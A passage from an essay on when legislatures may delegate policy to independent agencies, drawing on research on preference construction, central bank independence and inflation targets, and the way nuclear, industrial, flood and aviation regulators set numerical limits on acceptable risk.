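Slovic's explanation is that people making a choice ask what matters most, and lives matter more than money, while people filling in a figure weigh one against the other. Neither method is a better guide to what people really want. He concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* presents this as a main theme of three decades of research on decisions. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) found that preferences about risk reverse depending on how people are asked.

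A government could commission two honest polls and get opposite mandates. Answers about whether to choose the safer option would favour strict limits, while answers about what safety was worth would favour loose ones. Each poll might give the same result year after year. A preference that people keep after considering what they would give up for it should lead to roughly the same policy whichever question the pollster asks.

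Constructed preferences can be reliable. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated these reversals in experimental markets, where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Voters have similar experience with inflation, because they see prices change every month and can compare one government's record with another's. They have almost no such experience with rare catastrophes. A country could face an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 for decades without any event that would help its citizens tell which. Their preferences about limits on such risks will therefore probably continue to depend more on how the question is asked than their preferences about inflation do.

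Slovic and two colleagues argued that people who design surveys to put a value on the environment should act "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who help people build a view they can defend. This is sensible advice, but an agency that designed its own public consultation could shape the mandate it would later appeal to.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Citizens can share a goal without sharing reasons for it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral outlooks could all endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, which a group will abandon once it is strong enough to impose its own terms. Groups in an overlapping consensus will keep to the principles even then, because they believe in them.

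Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, focused on cases where people disagree about principles but agree on particulars. They may all support a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of criminal punishment. Some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. He called these agreements "incompletely theorized". Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, added that when judges and others in legal disputes disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

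The agreement behind many regulators is incomplete in another way. Sunstein observes that legislators have often been able to create large agencies only by agreeing on words such as "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". He warns, in a passage quoted in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), that such agreements can conceal widespread disagreement about particular cases.

An independent agency needs a settled preference that is closer to the speed limit than to the margin of safety. This preference requires less depth than Rawls's consensus, since people may support a 2% inflation target for unrelated and even selfish reasons, but it requires more detail, because principles of justice do not specify where an official should set a limit. Rawls's contrast between a consensus and a truce still matters for stability. A risk limit that two parties accept only because neither can defeat the other may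 not last beyond the next landslide election.

Tucker asks for consensus among the parties and the public on the goals that agencies pursue. He says in The Regulatory Review that he is not looking for an overlapping consensus, which he equates with a lowest common denominator, but that remark concerns the design of agencies. He wants their design to satisfy several conceptions of democracy and the rule of law at once.

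Moving to particulars will not always produce agreement, because people may disagree about those too. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational scale. Breyer saw good arguments on opposing sides, and predicted that if a group of friends each ranked crimes by how much punishment they deserved, their lists would differ. The commission could at least fall back on what judges had been doing, but a regulator of a new hazard has no such record.

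### What counts as evidence

Polls are the cheapest evidence of breadth, and they are more informative when people can say they have not thought about a subject. Zaller reports that when a survey offered that option on President George W. Bush's tax cuts, 53% of the least informed and 24% of the best informed gave no opinion. Polls may also miss opinions that will matter later. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls showed no such depth of feeling, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Similarly, a public that has tolerated the risk of a rare disaster for years may refuse to tolerate it after an accident.

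A statute that survives changes of government is better evidence of agreement between parties than a newly passed one, because its opponents have had a chance to repeal it. A Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997, and the Conservative governments that followed kept the arrangement. Survival is stronger evidence where repeal is easy. Tucker notes that the British Parliament can legislate easily, whereas American laws are hard to pass and hard to change. An American statute may last only because its opponents never controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency with enough votes to repeal it.

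Two parties can leave a statutory phrase like "adequate margin of safety" in place for decades while their appointees read it differently. Its survival is then evidence only that the parties agree on a direction. Tucker appeals to Edmund Burke's idea that institutions gain legitimacy by standing the test of time. A new agency cannot have passed that test, but its goal might have if ministers had already pursued it under governments of different parties.

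Polls and statutes are weak evidence of whether people would keep a preference after hearing the arguments against it. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls test this more directly by giving a random sample of people evidence and time for discussion before asking what they think, but the rest of the public will not have gone through the same process.

### Whose preferences count

If Converse is right, counting everyone's answers equally includes many that are close to random. Counting only the issue public, the people who follow an issue closely, would remove that noise, but they are often the people with the most to gain or lose. It seems better to count everyone and pay particular attention to whether people with firm views are on opposite sides.

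People outside the electorate may also bear the risk. Page and Shapiro recall that James Mill, in his 1820 defence of representative government, saw no need to give women the vote because he thought their husbands and fathers would look after their interests. Foreigners and future people are in a similar position when a country accepts a risk that could affect them. Suppose the industry in the earlier example also endangers another 100 people across the border, who get none of the benefits, and 80 of them accept no risk. Then 120 of the 200 people accept none, and the median accepted risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to zero. Including future people might change the median again, but nobody can ask them what risk they would accept.

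Still, one reason to base the settled-preferences condition on citizens' views is that it protects people from losing control of a policy to officials they cannot remove, and foreigners never had that control. Foreigners do have a claim not to suffer serious harm for someone else's benefit, whether or not an agency is independent. If a nation's citizens had a settled wish to build dangerous plants on a neighbour's border, their agreement would answer Tucker's worry about legitimacy at home but not the neighbour's complaint.

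Future citizens are a harder case because they will have votes, and an insulated agency may be working against what they want. This is another reason for mandates that a later parliament can revise, at least for risks that would leave that parliament able to revise them.

### Is there a public will to find?

Jackson (2024) argues in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation* that the search for public preferences rests on a mistake. She criticises the "transmission belt" theory, in which the voters have a will, Congress writes it into statutes and agencies apply it mechanically. She argues that a country of hundreds of millions has no single will. Many voters get their views from politicians and activists, and their survey answers change with the wording of the question. They may all favour free speech yet reasonably disagree about what it requires. She also considers the theory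 dangerous, because a leader who claims to know the people's will can treat opponents as if they were not part of the people.

Jackson argues that democratic legitimacy comes from representation. Representatives use their own judgement, but they act in the name of all citizens, who must have a fair chance to authorise them, object to what they do and have their interests considered. She extends this to administrators, whom she regards as trustees. If she is right, an agency's legitimacy cannot depend on whether it carries out a preference that the public already holds. Much of the evidence from Converse and Slovic supports her doubts about such preferences.

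The best reply is that the settled-preferences condition can work as a prohibition, which doesn't require a public will. A legislature should not insulate a policy while there is lasting, organised disagreement about its goal. Such disagreement is much easier to observe than a collective will, because parties campaign on it and governments reverse one another's decisions. Jackson's own theory helps explain why this disagreement matters. She cites the political theorists David Runciman and Mónica Brito Vieira, who hold that citizens are present in lawmaking when they can object and their representatives take the possible objections into account. Officials with secure jobs and their own budget have less reason to consider objections. This matters far more when half the country objects to the goal than when almost nobody does.

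This version of the condition is more modest than Tucker's, since a legislature can use it to decide when not to insulate a policy but not to set the agency's goal. For the 100 citizens and their three limits, no method of adding up the answers would show what the public as a whole accepts. Somebody has to choose a limit and defend it to the 65 or more people who wanted a different one, and if elected representatives choose, voters can at least remove them for it.

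## Whether an agreed goal leaves only technical choices

Monetary policy is the strongest case for the settled-preferences condition, but even there, agreement on the goal leaves officials with more than technical work. Hardly any politician campaigns for high inflation, most governments are sometimes tempted to allow it, and anyone can check the inflation figures. Yet central bankers still decide how much unemployment to accept while inflation comes down, and since 2008 they have also decided which companies' debts to buy.

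### Which came first, agreement or independence?

In the decades after the Second World War, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Many economists concluded that independence had lowered it, but a public that hates inflation might have caused both the independence and the low inflation.

The economist Bernd Hayo tested this idea in 1998 with the Eurobarometer, a survey that regularly interviews about 1,000 people in each country of the European Community. He estimated how strongly the public's wish for low inflation responded to changes in actual inflation, and treated a stronger response as a sign of greater aversion to inflation. *Why are price stability and statutory independence of central banks negatively correlated?* (de Jong, 2001) reports that the more averse countries had significantly lower inflation. They also tended to have more independent central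 banks, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

Two explanations fit this result. A public that already dislikes inflation may demand an independent central bank, or a bank that keeps prices stable may win the public's trust, which protects it from governments, so that aversion to inflation and central bank independence strengthen each other over time. Hayo and Hefeker (2001), in *Do We Really Need Central Bank Independence?*, consider the second explanation more realistic but concede that Hayo's data can't show which is correct.

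West Germany is an example of the second. Its central bank dates from 1948, when the country was under occupation and had no elected national parliament to consent. In 1956 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer threatened to change the bank's law because the bank would not follow his wishes on monetary policy. Hayo and Hefeker report that he backed down for fear of a public outcry. Memories of the 1923 hyperinflation had probably made Germans more willing to support such a bank, but their support played no part in creating it.

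Even the German "stability culture" may be partly a myth. *Inflation aversion in the Euro*, a study of 27 European Union countries from 2002 to 2010, found that the northern countries with this reputation gave fighting inflation less priority than other countries did, after allowing for actual inflation. This does not quite contradict Hayo, because people may rank inflation low in calm years and still react sharply when prices rise quickly.

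Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that central banks owe their independence to a strong financial lobby rather than to the public. In his account, financial firms dislike inflation more than the median voter does. He scored the lobby's strength in 17 rich countries for each decade from 1950 to 1989. A country gained up to three points: one if its banks could combine lending with business such as securities or insurance, one if somebody other than the central bank supervised them, and one if it had a federal constitution. It lost up to one point for a legislature split among many parties, where he expected a national lobby to have less influence.

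Countries that scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, legal independence nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation higher and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen took the score into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern was similar but weaker when he added 15 developing countries.

If he is right, central banks owe their independence to a well-organised minority. He also claims that if everyone supported price stability, "independence would be unnecessary". That doesn't follow, since in Barro and Gordon's model a government breaks its promise to keep inflation low even when all citizens want the same thing. But he also cites evidence that where the central bank is more independent, as many jobs are lost in bringing inflation down, and perhaps more. Some people are therefore harmed by the effort to lower inflation, even if most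 people want it low.

Posen's score is based on banking rules and political systems, not on what bankers lobbied for or what voters thought. Hayo and Hefeker add that several other studies found less support for his theory or none, and that inflation does not seem to vary with the strength of the financial lobby. Tucker asks why a Labour government made the Bank of England independent if it is conservative parties that lock in low inflation for their friends in finance. He answers that left-wing parties have more to gain from independence, because they would lose office over bad monetary policy, and that the arrangement lasts only if its benefits are general.

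In Britain, agreement on the aim came before delegation. Conservative ministers adopted an inflation target in 1992, five years before Labour gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The Conservatives opposed that step at the time and accepted it in 2000. Tucker recommends a similar order. He wants broad support for the mission at the outset and expects the agency itself to gain acceptance later, as people become used to it.

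More recent research tracks countries as their central bank laws change. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms that increased independence made monetary policy more disciplined and central banks more credible. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, although a country may reform its central bank just when its voters have become less willing to tolerate inflation.

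A legal guarantee of independence does little without powerful supporters. Belarus gave its central bank a high degree of legal independence, then jailed the bank's president when the government disliked his policy. But the supporters don't have to be the whole public, and the history of central banks doesn't show that broad agreement always comes before independence.

### Who chose 2%?

People who agree that prices should be stable may disagree about what "stable" means. Van 't Klooster observes in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that most central banks interpret the word themselves, because the law gives no figure.

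| Central bank | Goal in law | Who chooses the number | The number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Stable prices | Minister and governor by agreement from 1990; the minister since 2019 | 0–2% in 1990, 0–3% from 1996, 1–3% from 2002 |
| Bank of England | Price stability and, subject to that, support for the government's economic policy | The Chancellor, every year | 2.5% in 1997, 2% from 2003 on a different price index |
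| European Central Bank | Price stability first, then support for the Union's economic policies | Its own Governing Council | Below 2% in 1998, "below, but close to" 2% from 2003, 2% from 2021 |
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Its own policy committee | 2% from 2012 |

An election can change the inflation target without giving politicians control of interest rates. In New Zealand, a new coalition raised the top of the target range from 2% to 3% after the 1996 election, and the central bank governor then pursued the new range. The British Chancellor could change the target each year, but chancellors of both parties have left it at 2% since 2003.

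The European Central Bank announced its first two definitions of price stability in press releases. Van 't Klooster notes that the European treaties do not explicitly give the bank the power to choose the definition, and that few people objected when it did. Reversing its choice by law would require every member state to agree to a treaty change. The Federal Reserve declared in January 2012 that 2% inflation was the rate most consistent with its mandate. It declined to set a fixed number for employment, which depends largely on things it doesn't control. Congress has never voted on the 2% target, though it could replace it with an ordinary statute.

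One of Tucker's principles is that elected representatives should set clear objectives that outsiders can monitor. The British target meets this standard. The American and European targets are easy to monitor, but unelected officials set them. Congress has left the American 2% target alone, but this is weak evidence that it consents, because laws are so hard to pass.

All four banks ended up with inflation targets close to 2%. That may mean that the figure is uncontroversial, or that central bankers read the same research and copy one another. Some economists would prefer 3% or 4%. Voters have gone along with 2%, but few have considered the alternatives.

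### Choices inside the mandate

Even with a precise target, a central bank must decide how fast to return to it after a shock. Its main tool, the interest rate, has large but slow effects. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that raising the Federal Reserve's interest rate by one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years, and that prices begin to respond only after that.

Suppose inflation is 5%, the target is 2%, and lowering inflation by one point requires one extra point of unemployment for a year. A committee could raise unemployment by three points for one year and bring inflation to 2% at once. Or it could raise unemployment by one point for three years, while inflation runs at 4%, then 3%, then 2%. Both policies reach the target with the same total job losses, and a mandate to keep inflation at 2% "over the medium term" permits either. But the faster policy causes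 a deeper slump, which may bankrupt firms that could have survived a shallow one. Under the slower policy, prices rise by about 9% over the three years instead of 6%, so people on fixed pensions are permanently poorer and people with fixed-rate mortgages are better off.

Central banks have made different choices between controlling inflation and protecting jobs. When the pound fell after the Brexit vote in 2016, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose not to raise interest rates because, it said, doing so would eliminate 250,000 jobs. After German reunification, the Bundesbank refused to tolerate higher inflation, and a deep recession followed.

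Van 't Klooster calls such decisions political, by which he means moral choices on important and contested issues. He still thinks a government may hand them to experts if it can show that better policy makes up for the control it gives away. It loses little control if the central bank does roughly what the government would have done anyway. In his framework, then, agreement on price stability reduces the loss of control but isn't a condition for delegation, and the elected government has to justify the trade-off to voters. This is nearer to Blinder's view than to Tucker's.

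Van 't Klooster argues that the bargain has become much worse since the financial crisis of 2008. Central banks used to work mainly through short-term interest rates. By December 2018 the European Central Bank had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing. This lowers long-term interest rates, but it also raises the value of financial assets, which belong mostly to the richest 5% of households. The bank's purchases of company bonds favoured oil and gas firms in Spain and Italy and car makers in Germany. It also bought bonds from a gambling company and a low-cost airline, but none from sustainable energy companies. Governments might well have chosen differently, and van 't Klooster thinks central bankers have no special competence in such decisions.

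Under Tucker's fifth criterion, an independent agency should not make big distributional choices. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, replies that monetary policy now has such significant distributive consequences that banning distributional trade-offs would end central bank independence. He thinks this would be as undesirable as leaving the consequences unchecked, because delegation makes monetary policy more credible. He would rather look for institutions that can manage the tension.

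The political theorist Leah Downey objects to the long-term effects of delegation. According to IIEA's *Monetary Policy and Democracy*, she argues that how a state governs the creation of money affects whether the people and their representatives can steer policy later. A parliament that leaves monetary policy to experts for 30 years keeps the legal power to take it back, but its members may no longer know how to use that power. This would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the goal, because somebody has to notice when the agreement ends. Downey (2022) would give existing legislatures stronger powers to guide monetary policy.

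Reviewing Downey's book *Our Money* (2024) in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, Pino (2025) answers that every developed country has made monetary policy more independent over time, and for a reason. The trend does show that governments found delegation useful, but not that they could still reverse it, which is Downey's concern.

### Effects and choices

Tucker answers the argument from distribution by distinguishing effects from choices. He accepts that central banks were slow to admit that quantitative easing had distributional effects. But he argues that they did not set out to enrich some people at the expense of others, and that governments could have softened the results with taxes and spending.

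An official's intentions are a poor test of whether a choice is technical. If she knows that one method will favour shareholders and that another would work just as well without doing so, picking the first is a distributional choice, whatever her aim. It seems better to ask whether the bank could have met its target in another way that would have left different people better off. By this test, buying the bonds of hand-picked companies is a distributional choice. Using interest rates is mostly a technical one, because they are a blunt tool with no clear distributional pattern and a bank that needs to reduce inflation has few alternatives.

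Tucker's detailed rules come close to this test. He wants legislators to write major distributive effects into the mandate rather than leave them to officials' discretion. If a central bank may buy private assets, he would have it buy from as many sectors as possible and select the assets by formula. These rules would have prevented much of what van 't Klooster describes.

An agreed inflation target doesn't settle how fast to bring inflation down. That is a distributional choice, and sometimes a big one, yet it is part of the most ordinary work of monetary policy. Legislators cannot fix the speed in advance, because it should depend on the shock. Britain partly addresses this by requiring the governor of the Bank of England to write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, explaining why it missed and how long the return will take.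 The Bank still chooses the speed, but the Chancellor, an elected politician, must then accept that choice, object in public or change the Bank's instructions.

Compensation through taxes is also less dependable than Tucker's reply suggests, for a reason he gives himself. A central bank's mandate obliges it to act in a slump, while politicians have few such obligations, so they can do nothing and leave the work to the bank. He calls this the "grand dilemma" of central banking. The euro area has no elected treasury of its own to compensate the losers, and Tucker admits that his general defence of independent central banks "stumbles" there. He thinks an agency's mandate should be narrower the harder it is to change, and the European Central Bank's mandate rests on a treaty that is almost impossible to amend. Yet in the crisis of 2011 and 2012 the bank took on a much larger role, because no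 other institution could hold the currency together.

In *Central Bank Independence*, Morris applies Tucker's criteria to central banks and would leave them some autonomy but keep ultimate control with elected governments. Tucker has an argument against such control that doesn't depend on public agreement about inflation. A president who controls the creation of money can pay for favoured projects without asking the legislature for a tax, so Tucker (2020) concludes that the elected executive is the last body that should hold monetary power.

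That argument supports denying presidents and prime ministers power over money, but it does not support denying legislatures that power, and Tucker lists a committee of Congress among the alternatives to an independent bank. He and Downey both want to protect the legislature's power over money, though they disagree about how much of it the legislature should use.

### Banks, the environment and consumer finance

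Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz, the economists who write Money and Banking, applied Tucker's criteria to three American financial agencies. They think Americans' preferences for price stability and a resilient financial system are equally lasting. But they find resilience harder to delegate because the law sets no numerical target for it, much of the evidence is confidential information about particular banks, and nobody can yet predict reliably how much a given rule will strengthen the system. They still find the case for independence compelling in both fields because the temptation to relax the rules in good times is so strong.

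Tucker is harsher about bank supervision as it stands. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition of a bank, so legislators can judge their work only after a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is inconsistent with democratic values. But once politicians have chosen or approved a standard of resilience, he would make even securities regulators as independent as a central bank in protecting financial stability.

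Both American parties want to avoid another financial crisis, but they disagree about how much lending and growth to give up for safety. A standard that settled this tradeoff would be contentious. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 crisis, with almost no Republican votes, and relaxed parts of it eight years later.

Tucker contrasts unsettled public preferences on environmental policy, which Cecchetti and Schoenholtz don't discuss, with the settled wish for financial stability. The contrast is too sharp. Most people want both clean air and safe banks, but disagree about how much to give up for them. If agreement on the aim is enough, clean air qualifies for an independent agency, but if people must also agree on the trade-off, financial stability may not qualify either. Tucker's contrast is more convincing for climate change, where American parties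 disagree about whether to reduce emissions at all. The president has day-to-day influence over the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Tucker thinks this gives the agency some democratic legitimacy.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also had doubts about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Tucker's example of excessive delegation. When the bureau was still young, they found that neither its policies nor its tools were settled, and they saw no clear standard for Congress to judge its performance. They left open how independent it should be. Its later history supports their doubts. In 2025 the president's budget director became acting head, as in 2017, and ordered the staff to stop most of their work. Congress then cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding by almost half.

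Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also observe that Congress probably helped the Federal Reserve by moving consumer protection out of it. Running a contested policy would give a central bank's opponents a reason to attack its independence as a whole. Tucker therefore wants each mission of an independent agency to satisfy his criteria separately.

### After the inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2017 the economist Lawrence Summers told Tucker that central bank independence might no longer be justified, because the main danger was now too little inflation. Tucker answered that politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus that central banks provided after 2008. He argued that low interest rates angered savers, who vote, and that nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the government's debts.

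The public's broad wish for low inflation persisted when high inflation returned. Inflation reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and 11.1% in Britain that October, the highest rates in about 40 years. In exit polls at the 2024 presidential election, about three-quarters of American voters said inflation had caused their families hardship. No major party in either country proposed a higher inflation target, and both central banks kept theirs at 2%.

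Confidence in the agencies held up less well. In 2022, for the first time since surveys on the question began in 1999, more Britons were dissatisfied with the Bank of England than satisfied. Some probably blamed it for letting prices rise, a complaint that comes from people who share the Bank's goal. Others probably blamed it for raising interest rates to stop the rise, and they may have shared the goal only until it cost them money.

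In the United States, the dispute since then has been over interest rates, not the goal. During 2025 President Trump demanded much lower rates, partly to reduce the cost of the government's debt, while maintaining that inflation was already low. In August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations, which she denied, that she had made false statements in mortgage documents. The attempt led to the 2026 ruling that protects the governors. Other countries have seen similar pressure. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reported in January on political demands for rate cuts regardless of economic conditions.

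The Federal Reserve is insulated from politics so that it can resist this kind of pressure, and a president who wants cheaper government borrowing poses the danger Tucker describes in his constitutional argument. But because the law does not rank the Federal Reserve's two main goals, a president who cares more about jobs than the governors do is not necessarily asking them to break it.

Presidents can also influence a central bank through appointments. Tucker's example is Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman who put Richard Nixon's re-election in 1972 ahead of the bank's legal mandate. Tucker thinks that a specific objective in law limits what politicians can gain from appointments, because new officials inherit the old goal. The Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target gives less protection, since its policy committee adopted the figure by its own vote. A committee with enough new members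 could vote for 3% without involving Congress. A British government that wanted 3% would have to change the Bank of England's instructions openly and defend the change in Parliament.

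## How safety regulators chose acceptable levels of risk

Voters have little experience of rare disasters, so safety regulators had even less public opinion to guide them than the central bankers who chose a 2% inflation target. In the best-known cases, the public had agreed only that risk should be lower. Legislators expressed this in phrases such as "adequate protection", and the regulator usually set the numerical level of acceptable risk.

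### One-tenth of one percent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the American nuclear regulator to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the term and left the agency to decide what it meant in practice, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 history. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), as quoted in the citation index Syfert, a federal appeals court called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the regulator.

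For two decades the regulator set no numerical level of acceptable risk. Engineers made pessimistic assumptions about certain accidents and designed plants to withstand them, and nobody calculated the remaining risk. There was no method for doing so until 1975. Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly what it was trying to achieve.

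The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed trial limits on risk in 1980. The committee considered estimating the risks a technical task and setting the limits a mainly social and political one, but it did both itself. It proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to prevent a death soon after an accident. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000.

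Industry also proposed limits. A trade association suggested that the most exposed neighbour of a plant should face a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute, put the upper bound at 1 in 10,000. Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic offered a choice of two limits for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, either 100 deaths from cancer or 0.1. Those limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and no calculation about reactors could show which was right.

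In 1981 the NRC held two workshops for people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft policy for comment in February 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final one in August 1986. The policy has two general goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical limits support these goals:

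- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year when the NRC set these limits, so the first limit allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second allows 1 in 500,000. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the second limit permits an average of one extra cancer death every five years, while other causes of cancer kill about 1,000 of them in that time. Around a plant with 10,000 neighbours, it permits one every 50 years, a tenth as many deaths, although the limit on each person's risk is the same.

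The five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, chose the fraction. This number was central to the policy, and the consultation did not change it from the 0.1% in the 1982 draft. The consultation did lead the NRC to reduce the radius for the cancer limit from 50 miles to ten, and to drop a guideline for weighing costs against lives and a numerical limit on core melts.

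The Commission reasoned that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern" about it. This is a prediction about people's attitudes, not an engineering result. The Commission added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant, so it picked a level that it expected to be comfortably below the most the public would accept, without claiming to know that maximum. This is a sensible way to act without knowing exactly what people want. If their limits range from 0.1% to 10%, an agency that chooses 0.1% will satisfy them all on safety. But people who would have accepted 1% may object to paying for the extra safety through their electricity bills.

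The benchmark can also change for reasons unrelated to reactor safety. America's rate of accidental death rose by more than half between 1986 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Because the policy tied acceptable reactor risk to that rate, a literal reading then allowed reactors to impose more risk, though nobody had decided that they should. The 1983 version left out sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its probability.

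The goals have less legal force than summaries often suggest. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), which draws lessons for AI from other industries, says American operators must show that the yearly risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and that of a large release is below 1 in a million. The 1986 policy imposed neither requirement. It omitted the core damage limit, proposed the release figure for further staff study, and stated that the goals did not replace the NRC's regulations. According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the goals mainly influenced guidelines for deciding when to require changes to existing plants.

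The legal minimum is still "adequate protection". In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider costs when it decides what is adequate, though it may consider them when it decides whether to require improvements beyond that level. Congress had therefore made one choice of values, that saving money cannot justify less than adequate protection, but it left the choice of how much protection is adequate to the NRC.

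### Sizewell B and the "Tolerability of Risk"

In Britain, the demand for public involvement came from a planning inquiry. From 1983 to 1985 Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence on whether to build Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast. He concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of nuclear risk, and that people had too little information to understand how the nuclear safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), judged it. He recommended that the HSE publish its thinking for discussion.

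The government approved the reactor in March 1987. That December, a minister told Parliament that HSE planned to publish a discussion document on tolerable risk in the new year (Hansard, 1987). The discussion Layfield wanted therefore began after the decision that had prompted it.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it. For members of the public, HSE considered a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable in almost all circumstances, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The 1992 revision set a stricter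 maximum of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, as The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limits on risks that people already ran. Its limit for the public was a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, which was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For workers it allowed 1 in 1,000, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs.

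Parliament had already required employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", but it had not set any of these numbers. In March 1988 the energy secretary told the House of Commons that the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, would consider comments and form its own view (Hansard, 1988). By late July, 24 organisations and individuals had commented (Hansard, 1988), a small response to an invitation meant to let public opinion guide nuclear safety. Most people may have been content to leave the matter to HSE, or they may never have heard of the document.

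The middle band also leaves much to inspectors' judgment. Suppose 10,000 people near a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, so the plant causes an average of six deaths in 30 years. A £10 million modification would halve the risk and save three lives, at £3.3 million each. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on the value of a life and the meaning of "grossly", and the band's upper and lower limits don't define either.

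### Dutch limits and the one-in-a-billion aircraft

Elected politicians were more involved in the Netherlands. In 1989 the environment ministry set out limits for industrial hazards in *Premises for Risk Management*, a paper the government sent to parliament with its national environmental plan. Officials began with the age group least likely to die, children between 10 and 14, whose yearly risk of death was about 1 in 10,000. They decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to that risk, a limit of 1 in a million a year. After a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people, the government made the limit legally binding for new homes near dangerous sites.

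Officials set a separate guide value for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills ten or more should happen at most once in 100,000 years at a given site, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely. This rule reflects a much stronger aversion to disasters than the American advisers' power of 1.2. The NRC's final limits included no such aversion.

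HSE later suggested its own limit for large accidents: one that kills 50 or more people should happen at most once in 5,000 years. The Dutch formula gives once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter. Both countries are democracies whose citizens wanted safe industry, and it is hard to believe that the Dutch dislike such accidents 500 times as much as the British do. The difference is smaller in practice, because British operators must keep reducing risks below the maximum, and Dutch local authorities may exceed the guide value if they justify it.

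In Dutch flood defence, politicians chose the limit. Parliament set safety standards for the country's main dikes in law, and its revised standards took effect in 2017. They aim to keep the yearly risk of death by flooding at or below 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind a dike, and they are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage. Experts calculated what each dike would need, but legislators voted on the result, and a later parliament can change it.

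Aircraft regulators based their acceptable level of risk on the accident record. Their rules for large airliners require any system failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour under American and European guidance. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators took that rate as the limit for all system failures combined and divided it equally among the 100 possible catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft has, a number they acknowledged was arbitrary.

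The "one in a billion" limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year and only just met the standard, system failures would still cause about five disasters a year. Regulators began with the principle that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than the old ones, which passengers had continued to fly in.

### Can regulators read a limit off the public?

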